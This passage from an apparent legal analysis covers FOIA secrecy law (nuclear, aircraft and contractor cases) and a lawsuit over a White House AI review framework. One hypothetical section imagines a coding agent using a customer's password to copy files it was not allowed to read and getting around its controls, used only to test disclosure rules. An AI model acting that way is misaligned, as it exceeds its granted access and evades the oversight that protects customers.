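Federal law could still displace these state laws. An executive order from President Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the White House's policy framework asks for pre-emption of state laws on AI development. DWT considered the California and New York statutes prime targets. No federal statute appears to have pre-empted either by early December 2026. SB 53 says that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. If Congress ended the reporting duty, California would receive no new reports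 but would keep the ones it already had. The exemption would probably still cover those, because it governs access to the state's own records and not the conduct of AI companies.

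## Nuclear and aircraft safety reports: the US exemption for confidential business information

A federal agency that wants to withhold a company's safety report usually relies on the clause in FOIA's Exemption 4 that covers "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". Congress did not define "commercial" or "confidential", so judges have had to define them in disputes over park concessioners' accounts, mishaps at nuclear plants, grocery sales and the redesign of an airliner. For 45 years, most federal courts asked whether disclosure would cause some harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, but Congress had added a separate harm requirement to FOIA in 2016, and courts are still deciding how that requirement applies in light of the ruling.

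### The 1974 harm test

The older test came from a case in which the National Parks & Conservation Association, an advocacy group, sought audits of companies that ran concessions in national parks and the annual financial statements those companies filed. The group lost in the trial court, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision in April 1974, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Morton* (1974).

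The appeals court treated information as confidential if disclosing it was likely either to "impair the Government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future" or to cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of whoever supplied it. Most other appeals courts adopted this test, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*.

An agency needed evidence of one effect or the other, sometimes for each company. When the concessioners' case returned to the D.C. Circuit in 1976, the court kept five concessioners' records closed and sent the dispute over the rest back to the trial court, according to ELR's *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Kleppe* (1976).

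Safety reports fit this test poorly. An account of a failed pump seldom helps a competitor much, and an agency that can demand such accounts can't easily argue that disclosure would stop it from getting them. Both problems came up in a long dispute over nuclear safety reports.

### Critical Mass and the nuclear operators' reports

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities that owned American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It had no legal authority over its members and relied on peer pressure. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991), INPO, which had about 400 engineers and other staff, gathered information on construction and operating problems across the industry and turned it into three series of reports. One described significant events, with their possible causes and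 effects. Another gave more detailed analysis and recommended changes in design and operation. The third covered lesser maintenance problems and how plants had fixed them.

INPO's analysts asked for comments from working-level employees who knew about the events. Much of the later argument was about whether those employees would speak as freely if outsiders could read the resulting reports.

INPO sent the reports to its members, to an industry safety center and to an insurer, and sent certain reports to vendors and contractors. From 1982, it also sent copies of all the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under an agreement between the two. Every recipient understood that it should not pass a report on without INPO's consent.

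In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a nuclear watchdog group, asked the NRC for the reports. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, and the group sued. A trial judge ruled for the NRC in 1986, reasoning that disclosure would make it harder for the agency to get such reports.

A divided appeals panel reversed that ruling in 1987. INPO had said that it would stop sending the reports voluntarily if they became public, but not that it would stop writing them or circulating them to its members. The NRC conceded that it had "ample statutory authority" to demand copies, so disclosure would harm the agency only if compulsion or publicity made the reports worse. The panel sent the case back for evidence on the reports' quality.

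The trial court ruled for the NRC again in 1990, this time stressing the agency's "efficiency and effectiveness". In April 1991 another appeals panel rejected that reasoning too. It found no basis for thinking that ill feeling between INPO and the NRC would do significant damage, and it asked for testimony from working-level employees. Two of the three judges also suggested that the full court reconsider the 1974 test. In September the full court set aside the panel's judgment and took the case itself.

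On August 21, 1992, the full court ruled for the NRC, seven to four. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains that the majority kept the 1974 test but confined it to information that a company must supply. The majority created an easier test for information supplied voluntarily, based on its view of what each side had at stake.

| | Required submissions | Voluntary submissions |
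|---|---|---|
| The government's interest | That the information stays reliable | That the information keeps coming |
| The company's interest | Avoiding commercial injury | Keeping back what it would not customarily release, for whatever reason |
| Test for "confidential" after 1992 | The 1974 harm test | Whether the company would customarily release that kind of information |

A company that is legally required to report must continue even if the public can read its reports, but anyone who reports voluntarily can stop. The majority thought disclosure would probably lead volunteers to stop cooperating, and it did not require proof in each case. INPO's reports qualified for the exemption under this easier test, although they might have failed the old one.

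According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the four dissenters objected that a categorical rule departed from precedent, conflicted with FOIA's main purpose and ignored the character of the information. The last objection matters most for safety documents, because the majority's rule gives an analysis of a faulty valve the same protection as a pricing plan. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, about nine years after the original request.

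### Voluntary and required

The majority did not define "voluntary". The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) advised agencies to consider how they had obtained the information. Bidding for a federal contract is optional, but bidders must supply whatever the agency asks of them, so the department counted that information as required. Even an informal demand could make a submission required if compliance was a condition of dealing with the government.

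A submission was still voluntary if the agency had the power to require it but had not used that power. The NRC could have ordered INPO to hand over its reports but never had, so INPO's submissions were voluntary. The guidance gives other examples of voluntary submissions. A manufacturer sent the Food and Drug Administration research data on a product at the agency's request, before any regulation required it, and a contractor handed over an investigative report under a "voluntary disclosure program".

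This gave agencies an odd kind of control over secrecy, since a regulator that requested a safety report could offer the company more protection than one that required an identical report by rule. The 1992 majority accepted this because it thought judges should not interfere with how an agency chooses to get the information it needs. Early trial court decisions were inconsistent. Three of them treated prices in contract bids as voluntarily submitted, without real analysis, and the department thought they were wrong.

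### Does secrecy keep the reports coming?

The 1992 ruling protected INPO's reports but did not settle whether publicity would have made them less candid. Some evidence on this comes from GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), which Congress's auditors wrote during the lawsuit.

INPO officials told the auditors that publicity would make utilities defensive. INPO judged plants against standards higher than the legal minimum, so a published evaluation could list the shortcomings of a plant that obeyed every rule. The officials said managers would then aim only to meet the rules, and individuals would be less open with INPO. These claims were mainly about INPO's plant evaluations, which were separate from the event reports in the lawsuit, but INPO's argument for secrecy was much the same for both. The argument is plausible, but it came from the organization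 that wanted the secrecy, and the auditors did not test it.

The NRC required plant operators to report shutdowns and certain other events directly to it, and the public could read those reports. It also released every report it received from reactor vendors. Its staff told the auditors that inspectors usually already knew about the significant safety problems INPO found, and that operators would normally have had to report them anyway. Mandatory public reporting therefore supplied many of the basic facts, even though INPO's voluntary system was secret.

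GAO did not compare how frank the two kinds of report were, and INPO's analyses may well have been franker. If so, that is a reason to protect the analyses, and perhaps the employees' comments behind them, but a much weaker reason to protect the accounts of what happened.

Secrecy also kept some safety warnings from the public. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year to alert operators to potential problems, but GAO counted about 12 more that the agency dropped over two years because INPO had already told the industry. One would have covered improperly set relief valves at three plants, a fault that could degrade a plant's ability to shut down safely. Another concerned a loss of outside power at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where a maintenance crew had misplaced a cable. Operators received both warnings through INPO, but the public heard nothing about their wider significance.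 GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

The NRC kept INPO's plant evaluations from the public more thoroughly, by telling its resident inspectors to read them but not to take possession of them or make copies for internal use. A FOIA request for the evaluations would therefore have found little or nothing.

The argument that disclosure reduces the supply of reports is weak where reporting is compulsory, as it is for the states' AI incident reports. The argument that disclosure reduces their quality is stronger, since a company can comply with a reporting rule and still write a thin report. An agency can respond by specifying what the report must contain and by treating the first account differently from the later analysis. The nuclear evidence supports treating the two differently better than it supports blanket secrecy.

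### Argus Leader and the end of the harm test

The Supreme Court took up the meaning of "confidential" in a case about food stamp payments to stores. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper investigating fraud in the federal food stamp program (SNAP), asked the Department of Agriculture how much SNAP money each store had taken in. The grocers kept these figures private, and the government had long promised to do the same. But the newspaper won in the lower courts under the 1974 test because the grocers could not show that disclosure was likely to cause them substantial harm.

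The dispute was at least five years old when it reached the Supreme Court. An appeals court ruled in a case between the newspaper and the department in 2014, and the U.S. Department of Justice cites that ruling in its list of federal secrecy statutes.

The Food Marketing Institute, the grocers' trade group, took the case to the Supreme Court and won in June 2019. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, looked up "confidential" in dictionaries from around the time Congress passed FOIA. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), he found two conditions that the word might require:

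- the owner customarily keeps the information private, or at least closely held;
- the government gives some assurance that it will keep the information secret.

The first condition, that the company keeps the information private, is always necessary. The grocers also met the second, a promise of confidentiality from the agency, so the court did not decide whether private information can lose its protection when a company gives it to an agency that has made no such promise. Gorsuch found no mention of substantial competitive harm in the dictionaries or the early cases, and he criticized the D.C. Circuit for relying on a selective reading of the law's legislative history.

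Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the 1974 test required too much harm. But he wanted a third condition, that release would cause "genuine harm to an owner's economic or business interests", which embarrassment alone would not meet. Breyer argued that people file requests precisely because information is not public, so a company's secrecy alone cannot justify withholding it. He wrote that the majority's approach makes a tool for examining the relationship between government and business unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so".

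Gorsuch called this a policy argument and answered it with another one. He wrote that FOIA balances several interests, and that one of them may be giving companies enough assurance that they will cooperate with federal programs and supply vital information. This is the same argument as in Critical Mass, with even less evidence to support it. A grocer has a good reason to stay in SNAP even if the government discloses its sales figures, because it would lose customers by leaving.

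The end of the harm test removed most of the reason for distinguishing voluntary submissions from required ones. A company that must file a report can now claim protection on much the same basis as INPO did in 1992, by showing that it keeps such information private. Whether the company had to file may still matter to other questions, including what the agency promised when it asked for the report.

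The court also let the trade group appeal, because disclosure would probably cause its members some financial injury and the government had said it would not release the data unless a court ordered it to. A developer that could show both could try to continue a case after the agency holding its report had stopped litigating.

### Boeing's documents on the 737 MAX

A court soon applied the new test in an aircraft safety case. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard, and five months later another crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane, Boeing modified it, and the agency eventually recertified it, according to Justia's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023).

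Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents the FAA had relied on in deciding that the redesigned plane was safe. The agency found thousands of pages, and the two sides narrowed the dispute to 86 records, according to Midpage's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021). The FAA sent copies to Boeing, which marked most of them as proprietary. The agency then released some with limited redactions and withheld or redacted many others, including Boeing's technical data and its methods of showing that the plane met FAA rules. The group sued in 2019, lost in the trial court in September 2021 and appealed that December, according to Flyers Rights' *2023 Litigation and Regulatory Report Summary*. It lost the appeal in June 2023.

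Flyers Rights' best argument on appeal addressed the question that the Supreme Court had left open. It argued that a company loses any reasonable expectation of confidentiality if the government has explicitly told it that the information will become public, but not that a company always needs a promise of secrecy. The FAA accepted that standard but denied having told Boeing that its information would become public, so the judges did not have to decide whether the standard was right.

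The requesters cited statements that officials and Boeing had made after the crashes. The FAA had promised "transparency" and "open and honest communication", and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject". The Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023) reports that the court found the agency's words far short of an explicit representation. The chief executive's words did not commit Boeing to releasing these particular documents or indicate that the FAA would release them. FAA policy also barred the agency from releasing an applicant's proprietary data without written permission. Given this policy, the judges thought general promises of openness could not have warned Boeing that the documents would be released.

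Flyers Rights also asked for four documents containing the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions. The exemption covers information obtained from a person, but the court allowed the FAA to withhold or redact the documents because its comments would have revealed what Boeing had supplied. The court held that an agency can protect more than passages that repeat or summarize a company's words. But it added that an agency can sometimes release its analysis without revealing the underlying information, and must explain why when it can't. The FAA had released two of the four documents in redacted form, which helped persuade the judges that it could tell which analysis would reveal Boeing's information.

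Another argument was that Boeing's methods of compliance had become a kind of secret law. The FAA publishes some methods it has accepted, and other manufacturers may use them. The court replied that Boeing's methods were not law because they bound nobody else. Boeing had developed them for the 737 MAX alone, and no regulation obliged the FAA to accept them for any other plane.

The remaining issue was whether the documents could be released in part. The FAA said that further redaction would leave only isolated, meaningless sentences. A Boeing paralegal swore that even the tables of contents offered "a roadmap" to the company's methods. The court accepted this evidence and the agency's Vaughn index, so outside engineers could not use the documents to check the reasoning behind the plane's return to service.

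### What counts as commercial

Because companies can now show confidentiality easily, requesters have more reason to argue that the information is not "commercial". The leading recent example is the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). Federal contractors used to file yearly reports giving the number of employees in each of ten job categories, by sex and by race or ethnicity. Chrysler had gone to court over similar records in the 1970s. Will Evans, a reporter at the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, asked for several years of the contractors' reports.

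The Labor Department notified the contractors and released the reports of those that did not object. It withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected. The judge used a sample of companies to try the dispute, and five took part, including the business services arm of the parcel firm DHL and Allied Universal, the country's largest provider of security guards.

The appeals court held in July 2025 that information is commercial if it was made to be bought and sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The government argued that the number of guards Allied Universal employs reveals how much it can sell, because the company sells hours of guards' time. The court answered that schedules, wages, work locations and overhead also matter, and the reports covered none of them. The government also argued that a diverse workforce helps a company compete, but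 the judges found that connection even less direct.

The appeals judges in the contractors' case relied partly on a 2023 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit said that Exemption 4 does not cover information that "only tenuously or indirectly concerns" the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. The two courts also agree that commercial consequences are not enough to make information commercial. The trial judge had mistakenly asked whether the data had commercial value, an error that favored the requesters. The appeals judges said that neither commercial value nor competitive harm is part of the definition of "commercial."

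Safety documents are harder to obtain than headcounts. The Ninth Circuit's list of things courts have treated as commercial includes records of the health and safety experience of a company's products, from a 1983 case involving the Food and Drug Administration. A report on how a product failed describes something the company sells. Information from a nonprofit can also qualify, because "commercial" describes the information and not its source.

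The Ninth Circuit's order on the contractors' data took effect on December 29, 2025. According to the timetable in Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026), a law firm update, the Labor Department would release the sample companies' reports by February 11, 2026, and the other contractors' on February 25. The data covered 2016 to 2020, so the newest of it would be about six years old on release. A hearing was due in March 2026 on a further dispute over reports from 621 objectors that turned out not to be federal contractors.

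### Putting harm back

Even after an agency shows that information is commercial and confidential, the foreseeable-harm rule lets it withhold the information only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that Exemption 4 protects.

The Media Institute's *Requirement to Meet FOIA Foreseeable Harm Standard for Withholding Records* (2019) describes a brief to the Supreme Court in the SNAP case, which argued that the grocers' broad reading of the exemption could not be reconciled with the foreseeable harm standard. Gorsuch based his opinion on what "confidential" meant in 1966. The newspaper had also made its request before the 2016 amendment, so the case was poorly suited to deciding how the two provisions work together.

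The 2016 amendment's harm requirement depends on which interest Exemption 4 protects, and that is difficult to decide. If the interest is privacy itself, every release of private information harms it, and the requirement adds nothing. If the interest is the company's business, the agency has to explain how release would hurt that business. Consistent with the second reading, the federal appeals court in New York looked for commercial or financial harm to the company in a drug case, *Seife v. FDA* (2022). This standard is close to the "genuine harm" that Justice Breyer could not persuade his colleagues to require, and it is less demanding than the 1974 test of "substantial" competitive harm.

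On that reading, the claim that agencies will stop receiving reports if they disclose them may have lost much of its legal force. It concerns harm to the government, and Breyer expressly gave no opinion on whether such harm is enough. An agency relying on the argument today would at least have to tie it to the particular report.

The other difficulty is that the harm requirement does not apply where a law prohibits release. If the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the release of everything Exemption 4 covers, the agency never has to show harm under that exemption. The statute's wording allows this reading, but there is reason to doubt it, because Congress would have written a harm requirement that did not affect one of the most heavily used exemptions. The Ninth Circuit declined to rule on either the harm requirement or the Trade Secrets Act in the contractors' case, because it had already found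 that the reports were not commercial.

The harm requirement would probably not have helped Flyers Rights win, because Boeing had said specifically that competitors would gain access to its design details, certification methods and testing processes. A company with a real technical secret can usually make a similar claim. The requirement is more useful against a company that wants to hide an embarrassing event with little technical content.

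### Applying the test to a model safety report

Suppose an AI company sells businesses a coding agent, and the agent uses a customer's password to copy files it has no permission to read. The company investigates, writes a 20-page report and sends it to a federal agency that has asked for an explanation. A researcher then requests the report under FOIA.

The company's report comes from "a person," which the law defines to include companies. If officials write their own assessment of the report, they can withhold the parts that would reveal the company's confidential information, as the FAA did, but they would have to explain withholding anything else. The agency would find it hard to use Exemption 4 to withhold a statement that it considered the company's fix inadequate, though it might try Exemption 5.

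Most of the report is probably commercial, because it describes how a product on sale behaved. The researcher would have a better argument that it isn't commercial if the model had only been used inside the company. The company would reply that an internal model is a product in development, and courts do accept forecasts of future business as commercial. A page on the number of safety staff looks more like the contractors' headcounts.

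Whether the contents are confidential depends first on how the company itself has treated them. Information it has already published in a model report or a blog post is not confidential. Sharing the document with outside testers or a cloud provider under a confidentiality agreement would probably not make it lose confidentiality, since the court found INPO's reports confidential even though INPO had sent them to an entire industry.

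A written agreement from the agency to keep the report private would satisfy the Supreme Court's second condition. If the agency said nothing, the company would be relying on a point the court left undecided and would probably cite the agency's past practice. A speech by the agency's director about openness would not help the researcher.

At the harm stage, the agency should have to review the report passage by passage. A description of how the agent evaded its controls might help a criminal, but Exemption 4 protects business interests, not public safety. To withhold that description, the agency would need to show that rivals could also exploit it, or rely on a different exemption, such as the one for classified information.

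| Part of the report | Likely outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date, product and a short account of what happened | Good case for release | Little for a rival to use, and easy to separate |
| How the agent got around its controls | Withholding likely | Reveals the product's design |
| Results of the company's private tests | Withholding likely | Competitors could learn from them |
| Names of affected customers | Withholding likely | Courts treat customers' identities as commercial |
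| Number of safety staff | Good case for release | Only an indirect link to sales or profit |
| Text the company has already published | Release | Not private |

This analysis could change depending on which agency holds the report. If the Federal Trade Commission had obtained it by compulsory process in an investigation, or if the company had supplied it voluntarily in place of such process, the commission could cite its secrecy statute. The U.S. Department of Justice lists that statute under Exemption 3, so the commission would not have to show that disclosure would cause harm.

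An agency that wants to be able to publish such reports can prepare when it requests them. The FAA accepted that a company cannot expect confidentiality for information the government has explicitly said it will disclose. A reporting form could therefore state that the agency will release the date, the product and the short account, but treat the technical annex as confidential. A company that filled in the form would then find it difficult to claim that it had expected the date, product or short account to stay secret.

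## The lawsuit over the White House's framework for reviewing AI models

The main document at issue in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 26-3064) is the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before their release. The government wrote it, unlike the documents sought in the 737 MAX case, which a company had written for its regulator. The requester, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sued four federal agencies in September 2026 in the federal trial court in Washington. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. No judge appears to have ruled on that refusal as of early December.

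### Executive Order 14409 and the framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on June 2, 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), he gave agencies 60 days to design a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" and to create a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer would ask the government whether a new model was covered and, if it was, give officials up to 30 days of exclusive access. Selected "trusted partners" could then use the model before its general release.

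The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, according to commentary on the legal site Mondaq, and the 30-day window replaced an earlier plan for 90 days. But a developer that declined could attract national-security scrutiny and damage its reputation, so participation may be nearly compulsory in practice.

Events in June gave developers some reason to think so. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Also in June, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted.

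The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE, but did not identify the participating companies, their terms of participation or the program's legal authority.

Officials finished the review framework by their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. An unnamed official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

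On August 4 the White House went over the framework with selected companies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects press accounts of its contents. The framework reportedly excludes open-source models and applies to closed-source systems whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, though it does not clearly define either standard. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the 30-day review. During that time, the model would be in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's employees would have restricted access to it.

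*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from these previews. Companies want to become trusted partners, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described that status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The founder of a legal software company told the court that about 100 organizations reportedly had this status, and that he could not find out whether his competitors were among them.

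### The request and the injunction motion

On August 7 the group wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. The group says FOIA covers the first two, which are White House offices. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six kinds of record: the framework's text, the companies involved in it and the legal authority for it, and the terms, companies and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE.

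The group also asked the agencies to expedite the requests. FOIA allows this when a requester mainly disseminates information and the public urgently needs to know about a government activity. Agencies have ten calendar days to decide. Only ONCD addressed the substance in that time, saying it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) partly supports that explanation. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the office received 13 requests, processed 110 and still had a backlog of 144. OSTP told the group to deliver its request by other means, which restarted the response period on August 25.

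The group sued on September 1, three days before the ordinary deadline for three of the agencies. FOIA allowed the early suit because the group was challenging the failure to expedite. The group asked for a preliminary injunction requiring the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

Judges seldom grant such injunctions in FOIA cases, but they have done so when records would lose their value after a fixed date, such as the end of a census or the expiry of parts of the Voting Rights Act. The group's clearest date was September 30, when a cybersecurity law that GOLD EAGLE relies on was due to expire. Congress later postponed the expiry to December, which made that argument somewhat less urgent. The group also pointed to the steady release of new models and to bills pending in California, where state senator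 Josh Becker told the court that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see".

By mid-September OSTP had produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all the useful text was redacted. The pages did show that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

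On September 15 the two sides filed a joint status report that narrowed the request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE;
- documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

The group had dropped its request for the names of the companies in GOLD EAGLE. Narrowing a request usually gets a faster answer, but the agency can still claim exemptions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the October refusal came despite the September agreement.

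### Thirty records, sixty pages

ONCD wrote the October 30 letter on behalf of all four agencies and attached a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a site that covers AI incidents and lawsuits, gives the contents.

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
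| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. The group got this answer 12 weeks after its request, which is quick by FOIA standards.

According to the index, officials were already telling AI labs on June 25 which partners could have early access, more than a month before the date on the framework. They drew the partners from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received. The index also shows that, in the files the government searched, the only record of the legal authority for either program is a draft of the executive order.

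None of the 30 records appears to set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the White House announced in July that the clearinghouse was already taking in reports of vulnerabilities. There may be no written terms, the search may have missed them, or the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security may hold them. Both departments helped launch GOLD EAGLE, but the group did not sue either one. The absence of the terms gives the group a reason to challenge the adequacy of the search, which a requester can do separately from challenging the exemptions.

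### Exemption 1 and the "unclassified" framework

Exemption 1 requires that records be classified, and Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets the general rules for classification. An official with classification authority must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage, so a record cannot be classified just because it is sensitive. In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for a new FOIA exemption for "controlled unclassified information", according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that opposes the idea. The Pentagon probably would not need one if Exemption 1 already covered such material.

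The group has good evidence that the framework was unclassified when officials finished it. The official who spoke to Axios implied that it was. The group says Executive Order 14409 requires classification only for the benchmarking process. The White House also showed the framework to company representatives, and officials may share classified documents only with people who have a security clearance and a need to know. A judge could ask whether everyone at the August 4 meetings had a clearance.

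The government can answer that an anonymous remark to a reporter does not determine whether a document is classified. The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely about the program as a whole, or officials may have classified the text later. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify information after receiving a FOIA request for it, if the government has not already made it public. But a senior official must direct the decision, and the agency must make it document by document. So the government needs to establish who classified the framework and when, and, if it was after August 7, that the agency followed this procedure.

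The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Executive Order 13526 defines Top Secret information by "exceptionally grave damage" and Secret information by "serious damage", so the framework's classification level is unclear from the government's wording. If the framework is Top Secret, the meetings with companies would be harder to explain.

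Even if the classification is valid, it may not justify withholding all seven pages. Officials could black out any benchmark threshold or weakness in the government's testing that the framework mentions. The group has told the court that it does not want the classified thresholds. The President's published order already describes the 30-day access period and the early access for trusted partners, so releasing the matching sentences in the framework seems unlikely to cause damage.

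The government has a better case for classifying the 28 records. A list of organizations with early access to a model that is good at hacking could show an enemy where to steal it, or whose systems nobody had yet hardened. Officials can classify a compilation even if each name on it is harmless. But officials sent the names to AI labs, mostly by email, and would have to explain how they did so securely. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, so Exemption 1 is its safest ground for withholding these records.

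### Exemption 3 and the 2015 cybersecurity act

The government also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for the framework and the 28 records. Congress passed the act to encourage companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, by protecting them from lawsuits and keeping what they share confidential.

The act bars disclosure of two kinds of information shared with the federal government under its terms. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of attack or a security vulnerability. A "defensive measure" is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or reduces such a threat. Agencies must withhold both "without discretion". Congress cited Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, so the act clearly qualifies as a secrecy statute, and the foreseeable-harm rule does not apply to the information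 it covers.

The act's bar on disclosure probably does not cover the framework. The bar protects information that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework and shared it with companies. The government could reply that a "defensive measure" includes a procedure, and that the framework's secure environment and access logs are procedures for protecting a model from theft. If a developer had proposed those safeguards, or if the text described a vulnerability that a company had reported, the act might cover those passages. It would not cover the length of the review or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

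The 28 records contain information from companies, since the government drew the partners from customer lists that ONCD received "for national security purposes". But a customer's name does not describe an attack or a weakness. The government's best argument is that developers supplied the lists so that selected organizations could find and fix flaws before attackers had the same model, which would make the choice of partners part of a defensive procedure. That stretches the definition a long way, because Congress defined the protected information in technical terms and did not extend the bar to everything a company sends for a security purpose.

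The act's expiry dates matter little for these records. Congress let the act lapse on September 30, 2025, restored it after about six weeks and later extended it to September 30, 2026. Another measure then moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The act was therefore in force when officials created each record for which the government cites it. Its saving clause also continues its protections for information that the government obtained before an expiry, so a lapse during the lawsuit would not open these records.

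If the act lapsed, the agency could not rely on the bar for vulnerabilities that companies reported to GOLD EAGLE during the lapse, and would probably fall back on Exemption 4. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups want an extension to 2035. Congress may again settle for a shorter one. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, described a House bill of December 8 that would fund the government through March 19 and briefly extend the act.

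### Exemption 5 and a document that companies have read

In its letter, the government cites the deliberative process, attorney-client, and presidential communications privileges under Exemption 5.

A privilege matters only if the document is internal. The Supreme Court applied that condition in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). An association of irrigators had requested documents that passed between the Bureau of Indian Affairs and Indian tribes during disputes over scarce water. Seven were at issue, including one that a bureau official had written and given to the tribes' lawyers. The government argued that the tribes were like consultants, whose advice some courts treat as internal. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests at the expense of others who wanted the same water.

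AI companies resemble the tribes in this respect. A developer that comments on the framework wants rules that suit its models, and it competes with companies that the White House did not invite. The D.C. Circuit, whose rulings bind the trial court here, applied similar reasoning in *American Oversight v. HHS* (2024). It held that emails between agencies and Congress about health-care legislation were not internal, because members of Congress and their staff had their own stake in the outcome.

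The government can distinguish *Klamath* because most of the documents in that case came from outside the government. Officials wrote the framework and presumably circulated it among agencies before any company saw it. On this view, it began as an internal document, and showing it to a few companies raises only the question of whether the government gave up its privilege. This argument is reasonable for earlier drafts that stayed inside the government, but much weaker for the final text, since the framework is meant to tell companies how the review works.

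A second obstacle for the government is that the framework appears to be a decision, and the deliberative privilege protects the discussion that comes before one. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears wanted memos in which the labor board's general counsel told regional offices whether to bring charges. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memos that decided against a charge, since they ended the matter and explained why. It let the board withhold memos that directed an office to bring a charge, because those only began a case. The court was concerned that agencies should not apply "secret law".

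The government could argue from the framework's date that the July 31 document is a last draft that someone changed before approving it. The deliberative privilege could then cover that draft, but the agencies would have to find and account for the final version, which the narrowed request also covers. The government could also argue that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so isn't law. The court in the 737 MAX case accepted a similar argument about Boeing's methods of compliance, but Boeing had devised those methods for a single aircraft, while the White House wrote the framework for every covered model. In *Public Citizen v. OMB* (2010), the D.C. Circuit did not let an agency use the deliberative privilege to withhold its informal policy on how it carries out its duties.

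The presidential communications privilege may serve the government better, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. It protects communications with the President and his close advisers, so the government would have to show that the framework was such a communication. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge on the same trial court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the executive branch. The White House went further with the AI framework and showed it to private companies. The ruling does not bind other judges, but its facts are similar.

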